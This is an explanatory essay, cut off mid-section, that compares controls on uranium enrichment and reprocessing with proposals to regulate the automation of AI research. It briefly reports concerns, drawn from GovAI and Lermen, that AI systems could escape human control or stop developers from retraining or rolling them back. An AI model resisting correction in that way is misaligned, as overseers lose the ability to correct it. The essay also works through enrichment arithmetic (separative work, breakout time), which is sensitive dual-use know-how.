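# Precedents for regulating enabling technologies: from uranium enrichment to the automation of AI research

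## What does it mean to regulate an enabling technology instead of the harm?

An enabling technology does little harm itself but makes other harms possible, cheaper or faster. Uranium enrichment is the usual example. The plants that produce fuel for power stations can also produce the explosive material for a bomb. Governments therefore restrict the plants, the machines inside them, the materials those machines need and some of the engineering knowledge behind them, instead of just waiting to punish whoever sets off a bomb. The end harm is the injury that such rules ultimately aim to prevent, in this case a nuclear explosion.

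Similar rules cover machine tools, digital files for making guns, research on dangerous pathogens, chemicals used to make drugs and explosives, and how much banks may borrow. In the past few years, the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems has become another candidate for such rules.

### From ore to explosion

Miners dig uranium ore, and a mill turns it into a concentrated powder. Only about 0.7% of that uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a form of the element with a particular atomic weight) that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. A chemical plant converts the powder into a gas, which an enrichment plant feeds through long rows of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that push the heavier isotope outward. Each pass raises the share of uranium-235 a little. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to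 3 to 5%. Continuing to about 90% produces weapons-grade uranium. Engineers still have to turn it into metal, shape it and build a working device around it, and somebody has to decide to detonate the device.

Lawmakers can step in at almost any point along the way.

| Point of control | In the uranium chain | In another field |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | A treaty or criminal law forbids anyone to detonate a nuclear device | The law punishes a shooting |
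| Possession of the product | Most countries have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, not to acquire nuclear weapons | An owner needs a licence for a gun |
| Production capacity | An agreement limits how many centrifuges a country may run | A laboratory needs approval before it starts certain pathogen experiments |
| Supply of equipment | Exporters need a licence to sell centrifuges and their parts | Exporters need a licence to sell some chipmaking machines |
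| Know-how | Governments classify centrifuge designs | A company needs a licence to show controlled designs to a foreign engineer |
| Scale | An agreement caps the level of enrichment and the size of the stockpile | A regulator caps how much a bank may borrow |

Real regimes combine several of these approaches, which differ mostly in whom they burden. Hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own a nuclear bomb, so a ban on possession places almost no burden on innocent people. Controls on equipment and know-how affect power companies, toolmakers and graduate students, nearly all of whom have no interest in bombs.

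Uranium enrichment is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and dangerous uses. The overlap is unusually awkward because the same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and weapons material, so an inspector cannot tell what a centrifuge is for by looking at it. Most technologies that governments control in this way share the problem to some degree.

Regulators therefore look for a chokepoint, an input that production requires and few suppliers provide. Ordinary steel does not qualify because factories everywhere make it, but specialised centrifuge parts come closer. A few licensing offices can control a chokepoint, whereas regulating production directly would require inspectors in every workshop. A chokepoint lasts only until another supplier learns to make the input.

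### Necessary steps and amplifiers

The term "enabling technology" covers two quite different things. We can tell them apart by asking how much of the harm would remain if the technology disappeared.

Enrichment is a necessary step in building a uranium bomb, but a country can also build a bomb from plutonium. It obtains the plutonium by reprocessing, which means chemically separating it from used reactor fuel. A rule on enrichment alone would leave that route open, so nuclear controls have to cover both enrichment and reprocessing.

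Borrowed money is an amplifier, meaning that it enlarges or speeds up dangers that arise elsewhere. Without it, the harm still occurs, but more slowly or on a smaller scale. Suppose an investor buys $100 of assets with her own money and prices fall by 5%. She loses $5, or 5% of her capital. If she had put in only $10 and borrowed the other $90, she would still lose $5, but that would be half her capital. Her leverage, the ratio of assets to her own capital, would be 10. Ignoring interest, the percentage she loses is the percentage fall in prices multiplied by her leverage, so at a leverage of 20 the 5% fall would take all her capital. Borrowing did not cause prices to fall in this example, and abolishing it would not have kept them up.

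When a harm requires several steps, its probability is the product of the chances of completing each one, so a regulator who makes any one step impossible prevents the harm. A technology that only amplifies the harm multiplies this probability, so a regulator who removes all of the amplification still leaves the original danger.

Imperfect controls also work differently for technologies that make a harm possible than for those that amplify it. A government that wants a bomb needs only one working enrichment plant, so a rule that blocks nine in ten attempts to buy centrifuges may still fail. A cap that halves an investor's leverage halves the share of her capital she loses in any given market fall, even though it doesn't prevent the fall. But it is hard to prove that a control on an amplifier worked, because nobody can observe the larger crash that would have happened without it.

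### The automation of AI research

Building a leading AI model takes a lot of ordinary technical work. Researchers write code, design experiments, launch training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data), watch them for faults and analyse the results. AI research automation means using AI systems to do this work.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outsiders some view of how far the automation of AI research has gone. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported its finding that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Leads" is AL4, meaning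 the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work depends on Claude's own grading. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of having its own product grade its own contribution, as well as the lack of any standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of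 its AI R&D work*. The rise since February is steep enough that a moderate grading error would not erase it, though a change in how generously the model grades could distort it. The index also measures who does the work but not how much faster it goes, which the evaluation non-profit METR examined in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Much of the argument about automation uses another term, recursive self-improvement, meaning a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. Definitions differ on how much human involvement it allows. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes an AI system that improves itself with little to no human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* applies the term to any process "by which AI accelerates the development of future AI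 systems". A ban based on OpenAI's definition would cover a programmer using a coding assistant, while one based on the stricter definition would cover nothing that Anthropic measured.

People worry about automating AI research mainly because of what the resulting systems could do. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research group, lists AI-enabled pandemics, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, large-scale disruption of work, and systems that escape human control. The fear is that years of progress would be squeezed into months, bringing these harms before society had adapted. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) adds the danger of theft, since a stolen model that can do AI research could keep improving without the skilled staff who built it.

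Automation may also favour dangerous abilities over safeguards. Lermen (2026) points out in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that success at coding or mathematics is easy to score, which gives an automated researcher a clear target, but nobody has a comparable test for honesty in AI systems. Dangerous skills are also often closely related to useful ones. He cites work in which open models trained on a safeguarded commercial model's chemistry answers also learned dangerous chemistry.

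AI research automation amplifies most of these harms, since pandemics and cyberattacks also happen without it. Unlike borrowing and uranium enrichment, it can speed itself up, because the AI systems it produces can do further research. Lermen models this as dC/dt = kC, where C is the AI system's research ability, t is time and k is a constant. The better the system is, the faster it improves, so its ability grows exponentially. Lermen acknowledges that the equation leaves out slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware and ideas that get harder to find, any of which could slow this growth. Loss of human control fits the amplifier description less well than the other harms, because handing research over to AI is itself one way people could lose control.

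People compare automating AI research with enriching uranium because both have legitimate uses, relatively few organisations can do either, and both could lead to something far more dangerous. If the comparison holds, a government could hold back a whole group of dangers by restricting the automation of AI research early, without having to predict who would cause each one.

### The case for acting early, and against

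The simplest argument for early control is that there are fewer actors to regulate. A rule that binds five enrichment companies is easier to negotiate and police than one that binds every group able to obtain weapons-grade uranium. Clymer and colleagues make the same argument about AI, saying that slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities gives developers time to settle on safety practices before more actors reach the frontier and coordination gets harder.

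Controlling a technology early also gives governments more warning. A large enrichment plant takes years to build, so other governments may notice it and respond before it is finished. In AI, Clymer and colleagues argue that how well society can protect itself from a dangerous capability depends on how much time passes between a developer telling its government about the capability and malicious or careless people getting it. They estimate that most of the relevant safety practices take more than two years to prepare. When they wrote, the American and British government institutes examined models only before outside release and could not track what companies used internally.

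Automation could shorten the warning further. Lermen calculates that 10,000 fast AI researchers working around the clock would produce about a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, while 1,000 people reading full time would get through roughly 100 million words, about one ten-thousandth as much. The estimate generously assumes that every agent writes continuously at high speed, but the number of agents is plausible. Mint reports that about 30,000 were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

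Some harms cannot be undone. Punishment after the fact works tolerably well for theft, because a court can order the thief to repay the victim and the penalty may deter others, but it cannot restore a destroyed city. Lermen makes a parallel claim about AI, that a highly capable system with the wrong aims might prevent its developers from retraining it or going back to an earlier version.

But regulating an enabling technology also burdens lawful users. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that technologies have nearly always helped to make more of themselves. Smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railway. He calls this weak recursion and thinks that banning it in AI would mean giving up new medicines and materials along with the dangers. A ban would also hurt safety, he says, because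 every leading company relies on AI systems to monitor other AI systems and to strengthen its own computer security. He does want to restrict strong recursion, in which a technology plans and builds its successor by itself, but he sees almost no evidence of that so far. He also supports outside evaluators, incident disclosure and audits. The remaining disagreement is therefore about which early measures do enough good to justify their drawbacks. Current proposals for AI range from reporting duties to speed limits.

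The second difficulty is that people can find substitutes. A restriction makes the controlled input scarcer and more expensive, which increases the reward for finding another material, route or supplier. Lawful users, meanwhile, still have to do the paperwork. A controlled step that was necessary when the rule took effect may no longer be necessary ten years later. Whether such a control works depends partly on how quickly that happens.

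The link to the end harm may also be weaker than it looked. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls the idea speculative and notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public while reports of its acceleration circulated. Clymer and colleagues, who want safeguards, concede part of this. They describe a threshold at which AI agents, helped by only a handful of ordinary technical staff, could within about a year reach the capability to kill tens of millions of people. But they call the routes to that threshold "speculative hypotheses" and say that AI may never cross it. They add that the spread of AI could strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating, though they still favour caution until society has shown that it can withstand such attacks.

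Supporters of early control reply that by the time there is certainty, the capability will have spread and it will be too late to prepare. This argument is more convincing for a necessary step than for an amplifier. A country without enriched uranium can't build a uranium bomb, even if other governments have misjudged its intentions. A limit on an amplifier is justified only if it delays or reduces harm enough to outweigh the limit's drawbacks, so its supporters should estimate the size of that effect. For AI research automation, any such estimate is still very uncertain.

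## Have controls on uranium enrichment and reprocessing held back the bomb?

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes, and even excellent designers can't build a bomb without it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, spent more than four-fifths of its budget on the plants that made this material. Its uranium bomb simply fired one piece of uranium into another, and the designers were confident enough to skip a test before the United States used it on Hiroshima. A plutonium bomb is harder to design because explosives have to squeeze the metal evenly from all sides.

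### The plan of 1946

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) contained the first detailed plan to control the production of fissile material. It is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose State Department committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants who wrote it. The consultants thought the problem was manageable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits seemed to be few.

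The consultants first tried to design an inspection system and concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Much of the work is nearly identical for peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge intentions. One enrichment plant of the type then in use would need about 300 inspectors. Talented scientists would not want a career in policing, and inspectors who did no research would not recognise a new kind of plant. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

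They proposed to sort activities by danger instead. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: finding the raw material, producing fissile material, or turning that material into a weapon. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and some power reactors. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for.

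The plan relied partly on "denaturing", mixing fissile material with something that spoiled it for bombs but not for reactors. The consultants admitted that a capable state could reverse this. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), questions about denaturing grew so quickly that Manhattan Project scientists met within weeks to reassess how much safety it offered. The consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move. Enrichment plants were then huge and used enormous amounts of power. The consultants thought this would probably always be true, but noted that no law of nature required it.

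Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments for violators and removed the great powers' right to veto them. Under the plan, the United States would share its knowledge in stages and could go on making bombs for an unspecified period. The Soviet Union would thus have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first and discuss inspection afterwards.

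A compromise on the veto might not have saved the plan. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, argues in Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He quotes the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, who decades later was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### The treaty and its inspectors

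In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, under which the United States shared reactors, fuel and training with countries that promised to use them peacefully. The programme spread useful technology and earned the United States goodwill, but it also trained people and built facilities that could support a weapons programme. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote nuclear energy and check that countries kept such promises.

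The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the exchange into a general bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, while the five that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep theirs but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Article III requires the countries without weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and it forbids exporters to send them nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards apply. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) explains that this technically allows any member to enrich uranium for civilian use. The treaty left the most dangerous activities under national control and relied on inspectors to watch them, an arrangement the 1946 consultants had rejected.

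IAEA safeguards work much like a financial audit. The operator of a plant records all the uranium or plutonium that enters and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. The basic calculation is:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero but rarely is, because every measurement contains some error. The IAEA's benchmark for concern is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. At a power station, inspectors can count whole fuel assemblies, so the accounts are reliable. A reprocessing plant is harder to audit because the plutonium flows through it in solution. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium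 a year and can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the benchmark. More frequent measurements and cameras reduce this problem, but the accounts alone cannot show that nobody has taken enough for a bomb.

Accounting also covers only the material and plants that a government declares, so a secret enrichment plant supplied with undeclared uranium would not appear in the records.

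### The suppliers' lists

India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries published a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment whose export triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the receiving country. The main exporters also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on guidelines that each member applies through its own export licensing. The group is not a treaty body and cannot punish a member that ignores the guidelines, but it included France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the treaty.

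After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. It had bought much of what it needed as ordinary industrial equipment. The suppliers responded in 1992 with a second list, covering dual-use goods such as precision machine tools, high-strength metals and the electrical equipment that controls a centrifuge's speed.

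The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997. It gives inspectors more information, including about centrifuge manufacturing, and short-notice access to places where a country has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors can also collect dust, in which a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal work missing from the country's accounts. The protocol is voluntary, however, and Robichaud counted 140 countries that had accepted it.

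In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group set criteria for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Until then, its members had only agreed to exercise restraint in such sales. Under the criteria, a buyer should belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply with its safeguards and have an Additional Protocol or an accepted regional arrangement. Suppliers should also try to provide enrichment equipment as a sealed "black box" that the buyer can operate but not copy. IAEA (2012) reproduces a letter about the guidelines that the group's chairman sent that July on behalf of its members. They included Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which had all once run programmes of the kind the group was set up to obstruct.

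Some governments offer nuclear trade in return for a promise not to enrich. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory and gained access to American nuclear technology. A country with a few reactors can usually buy fuel for less than it would cost to build an enrichment plant, so it loses little by agreeing if it trusts its suppliers. That trust has weakened, and countries are considering their own plants as insurance. RSIS reports that Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity and that an American ban on Russian enriched uranium takes full effect in 2028.

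### How much did the controls achieve?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Knox and Squassoni (2021) recall that in 1963 President Kennedy warned of as many as 25 new nuclear states within a decade, while his Defense Department expected eight. Robichaud lists the eight as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them built bombs, though South Africa later dismantled its own. After India's test the CIA named ten more countries that might follow, but since then only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired the bomb.

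These forecasts are weak evidence that the controls worked, because the forecasters may have misjudged what governments wanted. Many assumed that a country able to build a bomb would do so. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* attributes the limited progress of several programmes, including those in Japan, Sweden, Australia and West Germany, to a lack of clear motive. Argentina, Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all enrich uranium today without having nuclear weapons, so a lack of enrichment plants cannot be what holds them back.

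The effect of blocking a reprocessing sale depended heavily on the buyer's alliances, as two French contracts from the 1970s show. France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and the United States pressed all three governments to cancel. South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defence and stood to lose that protection, gave up its plant in 1976. France backed out of the Pakistani contract in 1978, but Pakistan, which felt it had to rely on itself, was already pursuing enrichment and built its bomb that way.

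Even when a supplier's refusal is well documented, its effect can be unclear. Declassified records in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) show that in 1954 the United States, then an occupying power in West Germany, blocked the sale of three centrifuges to Brazil. The machines were so weak that they would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Brazil eventually developed its own enrichment technology. The refusal may have delayed this, but the records do not show by how much.

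Robichaud thinks that security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions or force reinforced one another, and that the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, also stresses the treaty's political effect. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he counts only nine members known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave it up well short of a bomb. North Korea seems to contradict this count, since it started its secret work as a member and did build bombs. The norm's effect is also hard to separate from that of the controls, because a government that expects inspectors to catch it has more reason to obey the norm.

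The evidence suggests that supply controls slowed weapons programmes and made them more expensive and easier to notice, which gave diplomacy and pressure more chance to work. It does not support the claim that most countries lack the bomb because they could not buy the equipment.

### The Khan network

American officials worried about centrifuges well before anyone used them to make a bomb. A 1960 Union Carbide study, which Burr describes, concluded that a small, secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. The plant would need about four megawatts, compared with hundreds or thousands for the gaseous diffusion plants of the time. The United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, who chaired the American Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it "worth trying".

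Controls on centrifuge technology held for about 15 years. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in the mid-1970s and then bought parts through a network of foreign firms. Many of the goods had ordinary industrial uses, and if one government refused a licence, the buyers could try a country with weaker controls. The network later sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It made centrifuge parts for Libya at a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

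Montgomery nevertheless argues that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The stolen plans were incomplete and described a difficult machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan dropped a simpler design to pursue it, and Iran and Libya ran into the same problems. Because the customers bought similar parts from the same network, Western intelligence agencies could also trace their purchases. The Americans and British knew about the shipments to Libya by 2000. In 2003 they tracked parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had it stopped.

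His argument is strongest for Libya, which gave up its programme that year without having built a working enrichment plant. It is less convincing for Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Experts still dispute whether Khan's help gave Iran a useful head start. The trail also helped only because governments were watching it. They let the network operate for years while they collected information, and its customers kept learning.

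### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When inspectors analysed samples from its Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1992, they found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Safeguards had detected the cheating, but a decade of negotiation did not end the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a plutonium bomb in 2006. Because centrifuges enrich uranium and this bomb used plutonium, Montgomery doubts that Khan's centrifuges brought the first test forward.

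North Korea's centrifuges have mattered more for the size of its arsenal. It chose a better Pakistani design than Iran and Libya had. By 2009 it was probably making the parts itself, and export controls have little left to block once a country does that. It had earlier ordered aluminium tubes from abroad whose dimensions suggested they were for centrifuges, and Montgomery thinks governments could have made more use of that clue.

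North Korea is still expanding its enrichment. According to ExchangeMonitor (2026), the IAEA reported in August 2026 that a new building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026) adds that an annex to another plant, at Kangson, appears to have been operating since January. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a verification research group, that the country can now perform about 90,900 separative work units a year. The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of enrichment effort. VERTIC estimates that this capacity could produce about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for about 13 bombs at the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kg of uranium-235 each.

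That estimate is uncertain because the IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in April that any increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without visiting the site, Euronews (2026) reported. But satellite images showed construction of the new building starting in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, about 18 months before the country's leader visited the finished plant. Other governments had this warning but did not stop the project. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions, and an attack would have risked nuclear war.

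### Unequal rights

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into five that may have nuclear weapons and everyone else. Controls on enrichment add another division, between countries that already have the technology and those that want it. RSIS argues that a proposal to confine enrichment and reprocessing to the five recognised nuclear powers would deepen the inequality and increase dependence on Russian fuel. It also argues that refusing newcomers a technology that Japan already has would be unfair.

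The case for restriction is that equal access could bring many more countries close to a bomb. As Robichaud points out, the treaty lets a country build most of what it needs for a bomb and leave only the last steps undone. Some planned reactors will use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20%, which needs less further enrichment to reach weapons grade than ordinary reactor fuel does. But many governments see a rule made by existing producers as a way for those producers to protect their advantages. Their resentment grew in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed civil nuclear trade with India. India had never joined the treaty and had tested bombs, yet it gained access to trade that was supposed to be a reward for giving them up.

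This resentment makes it harder to strengthen the controls. Brazil, for example, has resisted the Additional Protocol, and the 2011 criteria had to accommodate the separate inspection arrangement it shares with Argentina.

### Kemp's critique

The best-known attack on these controls is R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, argues that nearly any country can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. The design dates from the 1960s, and the tools it requires have since become ordinary. A small plant is also very hard to detect. He concludes that governments should put more effort into changing countries' reasons for wanting the bomb.

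Kemp has in mind a centrifuge with a short rotor. A long rotor separates more uranium but has to pass through speeds at which it bends and vibrates and can tear itself apart. A short one stays below those speeds and is much easier to build. Gernot Zippe and other captured German and Austrian scientists worked out the design in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Zippe later reproduced it at the University of Virginia in an unclassified project.

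Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very few people and modest technical resources. Jenkins, citing the same study, writes that 13 of 20 countries with enrichment facilities had no outside help. Italy and Sweden were among the countries that developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. Libya's programme failed because of weak institutions at home, and Iraq's may have failed for the same reason. Pakistan took about six years to complete its stolen design, by Kemp's estimate, while countries that developed the simple machine themselves took two on average.

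These cases show that foreign technology is often unnecessary. They are weaker evidence of what a poor country could do today, because several of the successful programmes belonged to rich industrial countries. A country that has built one working centrifuge is also still far from running thousands of them together. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* gives the output of early short-rotor machines as 1 SWU a year or less, and that of Urenco's best as close to 100. At VERTIC's ratio of effort to output, one bomb's worth of uranium takes about 6,700 SWU. To produce that much in a year, a country would need at least 6,700 of the early machines, but only about 70 of the best.

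Controls that keep a country on the basic design therefore still impose a large burden, and Kemp accepts this. According to Nextgov's summary of his article, he grants that controls restrain the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb, and that they can hinder badly run programmes. Other enrichment methods may not be easy substitutes for centrifuges. Acton, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, notes that the United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on laser enrichment before the company in charge abandoned the effort in 1999.

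Montgomery offers the main reply. Kemp found that home-built programmes were faster, which supports Montgomery's view that foreign designs can hold a programme back. But Montgomery points out that the countries most likely to seek help are often those least able to use it. They distrust their own engineers and want a quick result, so they buy abroad, run into trouble and reveal their programmes. Export controls strengthen this effect by making the purchases slower and easier to notice. Montgomery also notes that governments tightened the controls after discovering Iraq's programme and Khan's network, so past failures do not prove that the present system would fail the same way.

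Kemp and Montgomery disagree mainly about how the next country to seek a bomb will go about it. Supply controls have a good chance of delaying and exposing a country that buys equipment abroad, as Libya did, but they may do neither if it patiently builds a simple enrichment machine at home. Kemp prefers to reduce countries' motive for seeking a bomb, which has worked best with those that have allies and trade to lose. He names North Korea and Iran as difficult cases for this approach, but supply controls did not stop either from enriching uranium.

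## How is the danger of an enabling capacity measured?

A centrifuge plant can be a distant or an urgent worry, depending on how many machines are running, how much uranium the country has and how far it has already enriched that uranium. Governments combine these facts into a single figure, the breakout time, which is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. They calculate it from the amount of material in a bomb, the enrichment work still to do and the work the plant can do in a day.

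### How much is enough for a bomb?

The IAEA's benchmark, called a significant quantity, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to at least 20%. These figures allow for losses during manufacture. At 90% enrichment, about 27.8 kg of uranium contains that much uranium-235. For uranium below 20%, which a state would normally have to enrich further, the benchmark is 75 kg of uranium-235.

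The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take 7 to 10 days, pure compounds such as oxides one to three weeks, used reactor fuel one to three months, and uranium enriched to less than 20% three to twelve months. These estimates assume that the state has already prepared and tested everything else. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA set corresponding goals for inspectors, who should notice the sudden loss of a significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, within three months if the material is still in used fuel, and within a year for less enriched uranium.

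Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, criticises both sets of figures, which an advisory group offered as provisional guidelines in 1977. He would cut the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, because skilled designers need much less material. But the right figure depends heavily on the designers' skill. In his table, a 20-kiloton bomb takes 5 kg of highly enriched uranium if the designers are very capable and 16 kg if they are not, and the larger figure is much closer to the IAEA's.

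Cochran's complaint about timing is harder to answer. A state would need 7 to 10 days to shape the metal, so under a one-month detection goal it could finish the parts before inspectors noticed the loss. He adds that even 7 to 10 days would be too short for the IAEA's staff to write a report and its board to take the matter to the UN Security Council.

### The separative work unit

An enrichment plant splits its feed, the uranium that goes in, into two streams. The product contains more uranium-235 than the feed and the tails contain less. The rise in percentage is a poor measure of the effort involved, because raising a tonne of uranium by one percentage point takes far more machine time than raising a kilogram. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*, the physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this problem in 1941 by assigning a "value" to each mixture of isotopes.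 The work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

Work = P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf)

V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed. The shares of uranium-235 in each are xp, xt and xf, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. If the masses are in kilograms, the answer is in separative work units (SWU).

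The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so F = P + T. The uranium-235 has to balance as well, which gives F = P·(xp − xt) / (xf − xt).

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and leaves 0.3% in the tails. It needs 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218.2 kg of feed, and produces 217.2 kg of tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed:

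Work = 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

Producing a significant quantity (27.8 kg) therefore takes about 5,360 SWU. VERTIC's figures for North Korea imply a higher ratio of about 240 SWU per kilogram, which would fit a plant that extracts more uranium-235 from its feed or loses some of its separative work.

Now suppose the plant starts with 60% uranium and leaves 20% in the tails. It needs only 1.75 kg of feed and produces 0.75 kg of tails:

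Work = 1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081) ≈ 2.2 SWU

A significant quantity now takes about 62 SWU. Part of the saving comes from leaving richer tails, which wastes uranium but saves time, so it makes sense for a state in a hurry. Most of the saving comes from the feed, as we can see by holding the tails at 0.3% throughout.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at this level to make 1 kg at 90% | Share of the total work already done |
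|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0% |
| 5% | 19 kg | 71% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 100% |

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 5% removes about 120 of them, and the centrifuges have to process the whole mass to do so. At 20%, only four are left, so the remaining steps involve much less material. A stockpile of ordinary reactor fuel therefore matters when calculating breakout time, because the plant has already done more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium, at 90%.

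### A deal built around one year

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months and wanted the deal to lengthen it to at least a year and keep it there for a decade.

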